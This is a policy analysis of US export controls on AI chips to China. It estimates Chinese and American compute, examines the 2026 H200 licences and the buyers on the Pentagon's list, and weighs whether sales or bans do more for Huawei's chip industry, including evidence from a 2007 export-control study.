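Calculating how much compute a given number of chips provides is mostly arithmetic, and there is also strong evidence that more compute leads to better models. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a New York think tank, that the compute used for a leading training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Developers would hardly pay for that if it did not improve their models. McGuire also considers compute the only foundation of the American lead, because he thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity.

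The AI policy researcher Zilan Qian disputes part of that list in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, and Chinese developers still buy specialized training data. If the United States also leads in talent and data, chips explain less of its lead, and withholding them does less to preserve it.

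The effect of chips on the number of copies is more direct, because every running copy occupies chips for as long as it works.

Most evidence on military power concerns what the Chinese army wants. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites scholars who found dozens of army tenders for tools built on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Procurement records mention command and control, surveillance, battlefield decisions and deepfakes for psychological operations. The tenders show that the army expects these tools to be useful, but nobody has published a measurement of how much they improve Chinese forces' performance.

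Some of the reported purchases are also tiny by the standards of an AI company. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, lists tenders and contracts from Chinese institutions with varying links to the defense industry. A research institute under China's industry ministry awarded a contract for four Nvidia A100s, which the United States has restricted since October 2022, to run a communications platform. Shanghai Maritime University, which has supplied a ship design institute, sought two A800s and ten gaming cards for the remote control of a container terminal. Neither stated purpose is military. A limit on total sales cannot stop orders this small, so the controls can matter only for uses that need thousands of chips, or for the quality of the models that everyone in China can use.

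Cyber power depends more directly on the model, since a model that can find and exploit a software flaw is already a usable weapon. In *China's AI runs on American chips*, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which appeared earlier in 2026, as the first model to raise serious national security concerns. It expects China to have an equally good model within months. In this case, the controls help by giving defenders time to repair their software.

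### Estimates of Chinese and American compute

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents. The H100 is slightly older than the H200 and has the same arithmetic speed but less memory bandwidth. To convert another chip, analysts divide its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. This measure leaves out memory, software and the links between chips, so it overrates chips that fall well short of their peak speed in practice.

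In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips that Chinese companies had bought legally, smuggled, made at home or rented abroad, and reached about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The next day, a second ChinaTalk article under the same title started from demand. Its author calculated that all the chatbots, business services, video generators and surveillance systems in China would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. If the chips that serve users work 55 percent of the time, that requires 431,000 of them, and training adds about 128,000. The author then assumed that only a fifth of all Chinese AI chips are at work at any moment:

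558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The two totals agree, but only under that last assumption. The author considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible, which would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million. Both articles treat 2.8 million as reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

By October the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, put China's total at 4.6 million and forecast 8.8 million for 2027, according to the Russian news site ServerNews. The institute estimated that American-designed chips would provide about 65 percent of the 2027 figure. It made this forecast before BIS restricted rented compute in November. It also estimated that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China does.

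McGuire found that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centers as their Chinese competitors, and gave the lack of chips as the main reason. But American controls do not explain the whole gap. 80,000 Hours points out that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and companies with so little revenue would have bought fewer chips in an open market too. Still, Chinese buyers sought millions of H200-class chips as soon as Washington offered them, so at least the largest companies seem to have lacked chips more than money.

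The difference is easier to see at a single site, Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026) studied it for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They measured the cooling equipment on satellite images, because a building's cooling capacity shows how much electricity its chips can use. They then estimated which chips Huawei had available to fill the site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts it at 81,000 H100-equivalents. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, that corresponds to about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the weaker 910B.

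Horinger, one of the largest AI data centers in China, has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which must therefore have more than 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow 74 percent by early 2028, to 141,000 H100-equivalents. It also found that the capacity of the world's largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. These figures show what a Chinese company can build at home with Chinese chips. They are less informative about developers that rent Nvidia chips in other countries, often in larger clusters.

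Jensen Huang argued on a podcast in April that China already has enough compute for the most advanced AI, because energy there is practically free and it could connect four or ten times as many chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that China does not have that many chips, and that his figure for China's share of world chip production includes the simple chips in cars and washing machines. The Horinger study supports this reply. Xataka cites an estimate that Nvidia's newest chips do 2.5 times as much work for the same electricity, so a Chinese site would have 40 percent of the compute of an American site with the same power.

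### What 879,868 more chips would add

The H200 licenses best show how much one policy decision could change these totals. On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the Commerce Department's licensing records for the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that by May 11 BIS had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, across 21 applications. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* has more details about the buyers.

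| Buyer | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 |
| ByteDance and a subsidiary | about 150,000 |
| Didi (ride-hailing) | 99,780 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu (search and AI) | 43,000 |
| BYD (electric cars) | 4,000 |

Tencent and ByteDance could each buy about 75,000 chips from Nvidia and another 75,000 or so from AMD. The same figure recurs throughout the records, so BIS seems to have capped each buyer's purchases from each chipmaker.

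An approval only permits a sale. The buyer still has to place an order, the exporter has to meet the conditions of the January rule, and Chinese customs has to let the chips in. Mathur notes that the records list the orders as "not shipped". According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since stopped them. Nvidia's accounts also point to modest deliveries. If its $2.4 billion of sales to China in the quarter to October 25 covered the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, each chip would have sold for only $4,000, far below its price, so Nvidia cannot have recorded most of those chips as sales to China in that quarter.

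If the chips did arrive, they could greatly increase China's computing power. IAPS estimated that the January rule, which limits exports to half of American sales, would allow about 890,000 chips, almost exactly the number that BIS then approved. It calculated that these would raise Chinese processing power by more than 250 percent over the projected baseline for 2026. McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, similarly estimated that a million H200s would add 250 percent to the compute China would install that year from domestic chips alone.

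The 250 percent figure is easy to misread because its baseline is so small. If a million H200s are 250 percent of that baseline, McGuire must have expected Chinese factories to supply the equivalent of about 400,000 that year. The Institute for Progress attributes 4.6 million H100-equivalents to China, including older, rented and smuggled chips, and the approved chips would add roughly a fifth to that total. The 250 percent figure becomes more relevant if Washington manages to close the other routes and China has to rely on its own factories.

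The concentration of chips matters as well as their total number. A single batch of 75,000 H200s would give its buyer almost as much compute as Huawei has at Horinger. In IAPS's scenario for DeepSeek, 280,000 H200s would have matched Colossus 2 in March 2026, although by November Colossus 2 was about four times its March size. In December 2025, McGuire had imagined exports of three million H200s in 2026, close to what the companies later requested. If four Chinese companies had split those chips equally, each could have had a data center with 750,000 of them. The three million chips would also have exceeded what Chinese factories could make in a year until at least 2028.

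The H200 is still useful for leading models despite its age. The Institute for Progress found that 18 of the world's 20 most powerful documented clusters in December 2025 relied mainly on chips of the H200's generation. Newer American sites have since overtaken those clusters, so chips of that generation would do more to help Chinese developers follow the leaders than to help them catch up.

### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

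Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Together they account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 percent. Outlook India reports that McGuire called this share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review.

The list is weaker evidence than its name suggests. Congress ordered it in a defense law that took effect in January 2021. The law covers companies that the Chinese army owns or controls, and companies that contribute to China's defense industry through "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. A company can qualify through a research partnership with the industry ministry, even if it sells nothing to the army. The main legal effect of being on the list is to bar a company from Pentagon contracts. BIS keeps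 its own lists for exports, so it could lawfully license chips for all four companies.

The Pentagon's listing of Tencent gives BIS a reason to look closely at the company, because Tencent rents out computing power and the January rule forbids military use, including remote use over the internet. The listing does not show that China's military uses Tencent's data centers. McGuire argues that Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek all have documented relationships with China's military and security services, and that any certification that they will exclude the military contradicts public information. BIS points to the extra security conditions in the rule. IAPS doubts that anyone outside China could check whether buyers follow them, since an exporter can neither inspect the chips after delivery nor monitor what they run.

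A company's absence from the Pentagon's list also proves little, because IAPS's concern about checking applies equally to Chinese cloud companies that are not on it. Even perfect screening of buyers would not stop the Chinese army from benefiting from better DeepSeek models, because DeepSeek publishes them for anyone to download. The army would not need to use the chips that trained them. A supporter of strict limits can therefore accept that Tencent is an ordinary commercial company and still object to selling it 150,000 chips.

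### The gap in months and by test

Measurements of the gap between the best American and Chinese models seem to conflict. In April 2026, Stanford University's annual AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7 percent, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. In June, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 percent.

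The gap looks steadier when measured in time. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and measures how much earlier an American model reached the level of the best Chinese one. Every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. By November 2026, 80,000 Hours put the lag at six and a half months, and in early December Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* put it at around six.

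A gap of a few percent and a gap of several months can both be accurate. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 when it came out on December 1, 2025, 6 percent behind the best American model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 154.0. But OpenAI's small o4-mini had scored 144.9 in April, more than seven months earlier. Percentage gaps can also shrink because a test has become too easy. If an American model answers 95 percent of the questions correctly and a Chinese model 92 percent, their scores differ by about 3 percent, but the Chinese model makes 60 percent more mistakes. Months are the more useful unit for security because they measure how long the United States has a capability before China does.

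The lag differs by subject. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring and judged it about eight months behind the best American models, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the model nearly matched them in mathematics but was weaker in software development, abstract reasoning and cybersecurity, the one of these that matters most directly to national security. CAISI also saw the gap widening, while an index from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis showed it staying fairly constant. CAISI used private tests, which developers cannot prepare for, but a US agency is not a neutral judge of American and Chinese products.

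Chinese developers have stayed about seven months behind through four years of chip controls, but this does not show whether the controls work. Critics can argue that the controls failed to widen the gap, while supporters can argue that Chinese developers would have closed it with as many chips as they wanted.

### Whether efficient methods make chips matter less

DeepSeek is the main example used by critics of the export controls. In December 2024 it reported training a model about as good as OpenAI's GPT-4 for $5.6 million, a figure that left out earlier research and experiments. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* suggested that the controls might be accelerating China's progress, because scarcity had pushed DeepSeek to get more out of fewer chips. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London foreign policy institute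 Chatham House, argues more generally that progress increasingly comes from better algorithms and more efficient ways of running models, so a policy that treats hardware as the decisive obstacle is out of date.

Both RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) and CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* attribute DeepSeek's success partly to gaps in the early controls. DeepSeek trained its model on H800s, which kept their full computing power under the 2022 limits. Its success is therefore weak evidence of what a developer can do under limits that actually constrain computing power.

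RAND also sees DeepSeek's efficiency as part of a longer trend. In a version of the same commentary in The Wire China, it estimates that over 12 years, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed would halve 18 times in 12 years, falling by a factor of about 262,000. Efficiency was improving fast long before the controls, and American developers kept buying more chips throughout.

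A more efficient method makes every chip more productive. If a new technique cuts the compute needed for training to a quarter, a company with 16 times as many chips as its rival can use it too and still has 16 times the effective compute. DeepSeek publishes much of its work, so its techniques are easy to copy. An efficiency gain narrows the gap only while the side with fewer chips keeps it secret, or if extra compute has stopped improving models.

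The critics' case is stronger for any fixed level of ability, because controls can only delay Chinese developers in reaching it. If American developers can now train a model that designs dangerous cyberattacks, a company with a sixteenth of the compute can train an equally dangerous one without buying another chip once the compute required has halved four times, which takes 32 months.

In practice the wait is shorter, because Chinese compute is growing too. A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. If the compute in leading training runs grows 4.2-fold a year and better methods multiply its effect by 2.8, effective compute grows about 12-fold a year. A developer with the same methods and growth rate but a sixteenth of the compute would then lag by

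log 16 ÷ log 12 ≈ 1.1 years

or about 13 months. The actual lag is roughly half that, so Chinese developers are doing better than their share of the chips would predict. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of doing this to its models on a large scale, and believes that stopping it and closing the gaps in the controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with these developers and would benefit from both measures. Efficiency is probably another reason. In testimony to Congress, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that China's AI industry focuses more on efficient models and wide adoption, partly because it has limited access to large-scale compute and capital. Comparing national totals may also exaggerate the difference between individual companies, because American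 developers divide their compute among far more customers and rival projects.

On the same assumptions, halving China's compute would add about three months to the lag. A one-fifth increase, which the approved H200s would have provided, would shorten the lag by about one month. For a developer confined to Chinese chips, a 250 percent increase would shorten it by six months. These estimates are too crude to forecast a particular model, but they suggest that even large changes in chip sales move the leading edge by months rather than years.

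Chinese developers say that limited access to chips is holding them back. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint, most recently in its December 2025 paper on the V3.2 model. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has warned that the company's shortage could get worse over the next two years, and Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow down, Hindustan Times reports. Lau's statement is more credible than a lobbyist's because a warning of delays can hurt a company's share price, though an executive may also blame chips for a product that is late for other reasons. Qian adds that researchers with little compute try fewer new ideas, which makes it harder for Chinese companies to attract talent from the United States.

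The restrictions on rented compute that BIS introduced in November will provide more direct evidence. Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, cites a Reuters report that GLM-5.5, a model due in November from the Chinese developer Zhipu, was already behind schedule and that the rule could delay it until 2027. A person familiar with another developer, Moonshot, said its major releases might come more than a year apart, instead of every six months, if it lost all its overseas compute. Analysts will have trouble isolating the rule's effect, because American companies began blocking distillation at about the same time. Chan expects the blocking to slow updates to existing models first, while the loss of rented chips would affect the large training runs behind new ones.

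### The best model and use at scale

China's best model can be only a short time behind while its use of AI lags much further, both in how many people use it and in how intensively. A developer trains a model once but needs compute to answer every question. IAPS calculates that 100,000 H200s could in theory let DeepSeek serve more than 800 million people a month, about as many as OpenAI reportedly had. That is more than 8,000 users per chip, which is plausible for short conversations. A model that works on a programming task for hours takes far more compute per user, so the same chips would support far fewer people.

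For much of their history, the controls have restricted training AI models more than running them. The H20's high memory bandwidth made it well suited to running finished models, and RAND called for limits on the chip in early 2025 for that reason. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. The controls cannot account for all of that difference, because ByteDance serves mainly the Chinese market and ChatGPT serves much of the rest of the world.

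Chinese developers have partly avoided the computing needed to serve users by letting anyone download their models. A company in another country can run a Chinese model on its own chips, so China's compute shortage does not limit how widely the model spreads. Many buyers also do not need the best model. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable small OpenAI model in five of seven tests. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a similar effect in Chinese factories. Open models take less compute to deploy, so manufacturers can use them widely and collect industrial data that improves later versions. The paper warns that even successful limits on training may not stop China from gaining an advantage there.

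The controls therefore constrain the most demanding economic uses of AI but leave many ordinary ones unaffected. The same is true of military uses. An army unit needs only a handful of chips to run a model that summarizes reports, but a campaign that uses thousands of copies of a model to search for flaws in foreign networks needs a large data center.

Running more copies of a model also increasingly helps developers make better models. After a model's initial training, developers increasingly improve it by having it attempt huge numbers of tasks and reinforcing what works, which requires running many copies. Qian cites an estimate that this later stage took about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55 percent by late 2026. Companies in both countries also report that their models speed up their research. If that effect grows, a company that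 can run more copies will improve its next model faster, and China's lag, which has stayed near seven months, could lengthen even if the ratio of chips does not change.

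## Whether sales or bans do more for China's own chip industry

A Chinese company that can't buy an Nvidia chip may buy one from Huawei instead, and Huawei can spend the money developing a better chip. A ban could therefore speed up Chinese production, and if the effect were large enough, China would eventually have more compute than if Americans had kept selling. But if Chinese production would have grown just as fast anyway, every chip the US allows to be sold there is a net gain for China. Supporters and opponents of a ban disagree about how much of the growth in China's chip industry comes from American refusals to sell.

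### The dependence argument and Amodei's reply

Jensen Huang argues that a ban gives Huawei a home market without its strongest competitor. In remarks he prepared for a congressional interview on December 1, 2026, he compared this to the race to build 5G mobile networks, in which Huawei became the world's largest supplier of equipment. He warned that Chinese companies could use a protected market to develop rival products and technical standards and then sell them abroad, according to IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*. Two days later, in his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee, he said the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology.

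Part of this argument concerns software. Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, the company's software, and must adapt that code before it runs well on Huawei's Ascend chips, which use a system called CANN. As long as Chinese developers can use CUDA, they have little reason to find and fix the faults in CANN. Huang said in November 2025 that America had to win by "winning developers worldwide", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US govt committee slams Nvidia over shared campus with banned Huawei affiliate*.

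John Villasenor, who does not share Huang's financial interest, makes a similar case in *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (Brookings, 2025). He accepts that Huawei was already investing in AI chips, but expects it to invest more if American bans create a shortage that brings it customers in China and abroad. Huawei has also sold phones, network equipment and other devices across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, and Villasenor argues that a company there might prefer a data center that works well with the Huawei devices it already has. That preference hardly matters while American chips are much better, but it could decide the sale if they were only slightly better. Villasenor therefore wants the United States to sell China highly capable chips, though not the best ones, to weaken China's incentive to catch up.

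Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks China will have an incentive to build its own chips whatever Americans sell. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* quotes a January 2026 blog post in which he wrote that the Chinese are determined to develop their own chip industry "one way or another". He expects this to take them many years, and argues that selling them chips in the meantime only gives them "a big boost".

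If Huang and Villasenor are right, Chinese investment in chips should rise when Washington restricts sales and slow when it eases the restrictions. Huawei's output should grow faster under a ban, and Chinese companies should keep buying American chips as long as they can get good ones. If Amodei is right, investment should stay high whatever Washington does, and output should depend on how quickly Chinese engineers solve their technical problems. Chinese companies should buy American chips only until domestic ones are good enough.

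### What Chinese companies did after the 2007 rule

The best evidence on whether a cut-off makes Chinese companies innovate comes from a 2007 export control. In June of that year, BIS began to require a license for certain dual-use goods whenever an American exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. Many exporters could not work out their customers' ties to the army, so they avoided any sale that looked risky.

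Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, found a natural comparison group for this rule. The draft of July 2006 covered 77 categories of goods. After companies objected, BIS reviewed each category's military usefulness, how much of it the United States exported, and whether China could buy it elsewhere. It dropped 18 categories and controlled the other 59. The four economists compared Chinese manufacturers that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with those that had imported some of the 18 dropped products but none of the 59. They followed about 10,400 companies from 2000 to 2013.

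| Outcome after 2007, compared with the control group | Change |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled products from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled products from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to controlled products | +65.1% |
| Active inventors | +30.4% |
| Domestic suppliers' related patent applications | +361% |

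The rise in patenting began soon after the rule and lasted at least six years, and private companies accounted for most of it. The importers patented more in many fields, perhaps because they were redesigning products to work without the missing parts. Liu and colleagues identified 1,321 Chinese companies that made controlled types of goods and sold to the affected importers. These suppliers' patent applications related to the controlled products more than quadrupled, but their other patenting did not increase significantly.

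The 361 percent increase among suppliers is less dramatic in absolute terms. It amounted to 0.07 applications per company per year, which implies a rise from about 2 applications a year for every 100 suppliers to about 9. The method may also exaggerate the increase, because the tax records that link suppliers to buyers begin in 2014 and the economists assumed that the same links existed before 2007. A company that won an importer's business with a substitute it invented in 2010 would count as an existing supplier that the rule had spurred to innovate.

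The increase in research spending is less certain than the increase in patents. When the economists paired each affected importer with a very similar unaffected one, the effects on patents and inventors remained statistically significant, but the effect on research spending did not. Another check, on a much smaller sample, gave effects of similar size, but several were not significant. The economists also counted only the patents that China's patent office later granted, because the office should reject copies of foreign inventions. The number of granted patents rose too.

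Government programs could explain part of the difference. In 2006 Beijing adopted a 15-year science plan whose major projects included high-end chips and chipmaking equipment. Electrical machinery, the customs category that contains semiconductors, was one of the two largest categories of controlled products. The comparison accounts for each company's county and earlier research record, but the rule's effect would be hard to separate from that of state money for the same products.

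Even so, the study counts against the view that Chinese companies would have put in the same effort regardless. Other episodes fit the same pattern. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that Napoleonic France mechanized its cotton spinning faster where a blockade kept out British competition, with lasting effects on industry. They also cite evidence that China's own cuts to rare-earth exports in 2010 led foreign companies that used the metals to innovate more.

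### From more patents to better chips

A patent application shows that a company is trying to invent something, but not that it has a working replacement for a lost American component. The study did not measure whether the new Chinese products were as good as the imports or available in sufficient quantity. Relative to the control group, the affected importers' sales fell by 3.4 percent and their capital by 5.7 percent, so the additional research does not seem to have fully compensated them by 2013. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the innovation lasted, whether it made companies more productive, and whether export controls were worthwhile overall.

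Leading-edge chips are also much harder to replace than most goods on the 2007 list. In 2008, a company that decided to make a controlled component could usually still buy foreign machines to make it. Today Washington restricts the AI chip, the high-bandwidth memory attached to it and the most advanced machines for making both. Extra research spending will achieve less if researchers cannot get the equipment. But China's engineers and public funds are far more plentiful than in 2007, and a single successful AI chip would have an enormous market. The response to today's controls could therefore be larger or smaller than the response to the 2007 rule, and nobody has yet done a comparable study of them.

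The study also measured what happened when Washington imposed a control, but not what happens when it relaxes one, as it did for the H200 in January 2026. A Chinese company that has spent three years building a research team may keep it when American chips return, especially if it expects another ban. Even if refusing to sell stimulated Huawei in 2022, resuming sales now may not have the opposite effect.

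### Huawei's output in 2026

In a 2025 report to the US government, which The Wire China reviewed, Nvidia predicted that Huawei's production and sales "will soar" if Nvidia stayed out of China, and that Huawei would sell a million AI chips that year. Howard Lutnick told Congress that China could make only 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. Epoch AI later estimated Huawei's production at 800,000, much closer to Nvidia's figure. Lutnick's estimate may have been low partly because he counted only what China could make, while many of Huawei's chips that year reportedly contained processors that TSMC had made in Taiwan.

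Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to data from the research company IDC reported in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Nvidia's shipments fell by 44 percent to 678,000. That left Nvidia with 34 percent of the market and Huawei with 28 percent.

IDC's figures conflict with Huang's claim that Nvidia's share had gone from 95 percent to zero. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* dates that claim to October 2025. IDC did not say which Nvidia products it counted. Its figures may include less powerful cards that need no license, or smuggled chips that Nvidia does not record as Chinese sales.

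In the same figures, shipments of GPUs, the type Nvidia makes, fell by about 350,000 from a year earlier, while shipments of other AI chips, nearly all of them Chinese, rose by about 450,000. Chinese chips more than replaced the lost GPUs in number, but not in performance, because a Huawei chip is much less powerful than a good Nvidia one.

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips this year, about a quarter of Nvidia's number. Its current flagship, the Ascend 950, performs about a thousand trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of

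1,000 × 8 = 8,000

Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the processing performance of Nvidia's H200 and more than three times that of the H20. Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 at 4-bit arithmetic. Huawei's 2026 chips together provide the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

Delivering all the H200-class chips that BIS had approved by May would therefore have given China as much new compute as Huawei's entire production this year. This supports Amodei's point about a boost and also explains why Huawei might fear the competition.

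### What limits Huawei

The most immediate shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI based its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output on how much of this memory Huawei could obtain.

| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
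| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16 percent of these chips combine a Huawei design with Chinese HBM. About a third depend on foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign HBM this year. The 950PR does not need HBM, but the ordinary memory it uses has less than half the bandwidth of the 950DT's, so it is poorly suited to generating long answers. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output might stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028.

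The second limit is the machinery that makes the processors. A lithography machine prints a chip's circuits onto silicon, and American and allied controls stop China from buying the most advanced models. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, can fit about 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, while TSMC can fit 224 million using the process for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until 2030, since China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines before then.

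Huawei could make up for this with larger chips, but a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of usable pieces is

usable share = e^(−D × A)

where *D* is the number of defects per square centimeter and *A* is the area. With 0.2 defects per square centimeter, a made-up figure, 26 percent of pieces measuring 665 square millimeters would work, compared with 45 percent of pieces measuring 400. Those are roughly the sizes Huawei used in its 2025 chip and in the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the pieces to get more usable ones, because it can no longer rely on processors from TSMC. That would help explain why, as McGuire noticed, Huawei's own plans showed its 2026 chip as less powerful than the one before it.

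Huawei does better at linking chips together. One of its systems connects 384 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. Huawei says customers have installed more than 1,000 systems based on the older 910C (City News Service, *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, 2026). Connecting more chips makes a single machine more powerful but doesn't increase the number of chips Huawei has to sell.

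These limits weaken the claim that a ban has greatly increased Huawei's production so far. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent because parts were scarce. A company that can raise its price that much already has more customers than it can supply. Keeping Nvidia out gives Huawei still more customers, which this year probably meant higher prices and longer waits for Chinese buyers. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's B300 offered 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT, assuming a price of $20,000 for the 950DT. At the new price of about $37,000, the B300 offers more than six times as much.

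The extra profit could still increase production later. Huawei can use it to fund research or to pay the Chinese memory maker CXMT in advance for a new factory, much as Nvidia's purchase commitments encourage its suppliers to expand. The 2007 study found that the research most closely related to the controlled products took place among domestic suppliers, and CXMT is now in a similar position. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. After that, the weakness of Huawei's processors will be a greater constraint than its HBM supply.

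Evidence that Huawei is struggling mainly supports the controls on equipment and memory, which restrict what it can make. It is less relevant to the ban on finished chips, which affects how many customers Huawei has. McGuire told The Wire China that Nvidia owes much of its lead over Huawei to the equipment controls. Washington could keep those controls and allow H200 sales, and if Huang is right about competition, that combination would hold Huawei back most. Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the equipment controls in June 2026 as crucial to America's technological lead, The Korea Times reports, six months after the administration decided to allow H200 sales.

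### Huawei's ambitions abroad

Huawei can't yet succeed in AI chips as it did in 5G. Nvidia claimed in its report that Huawei had the flexibility "to satisfy global AI chip demand", partly because it had reportedly obtained two to three million AI chips from TSMC through an intermediary. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, asked The Wire China why Huawei would have needed TSMC if it could make that many chips itself. He also compared the stockpile with American production from the start of 2025 to the end of 2026, which he estimated to be equivalent to more than 60 million of Huawei's 910C chips.

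A company that cannot supply its home market has few chips left to export, though The Straits Times reports that Huawei is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt and that Beijing supports an effort to sell Chinese AI technology abroad. The comparison with 5G is also weaker because the United States had no major maker of 5G network equipment to compete with Huawei, whereas it has the world's leading designer of AI chips. Villasenor's concern about Huawei's phones and networks would become serious if Huawei's chips nearly matched Nvidia's in quality. Huawei plans to release new chips in 2027, 2028 and 2029 and to double their computing power with each generation, but Somala and Bye expect it to remain about four years behind Nvidia through 2030 because Nvidia will be improving too.

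### DeepSeek's move to Ascend

The change in software is further along. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in a data center in Inner Mongolia to run its models, according to The Straits Times. That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year, and about as much compute as Huawei has at Horinger. The business publication Inc. Russia reported that in late November 2026 DeepSeek released an update to its DeepInfer software that makes models run better on the 950DT.

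This is the kind of work Huang fears losing. When one of China's best AI developers improves the software for Ascend, the chips become more useful to Huawei's other customers, and each new customer gives other developers more reason to contribute. If DeepSeek could have bought as many Nvidia chips as it wanted, its engineers would probably have spent less time on Huawei's.

But the move to Chinese chips is mainly for running models. The leading Chinese developers still train theirs largely on Nvidia chips, and unreliable software does more harm to a long training run. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. They could still train on Chinese chips, but it would cost more.

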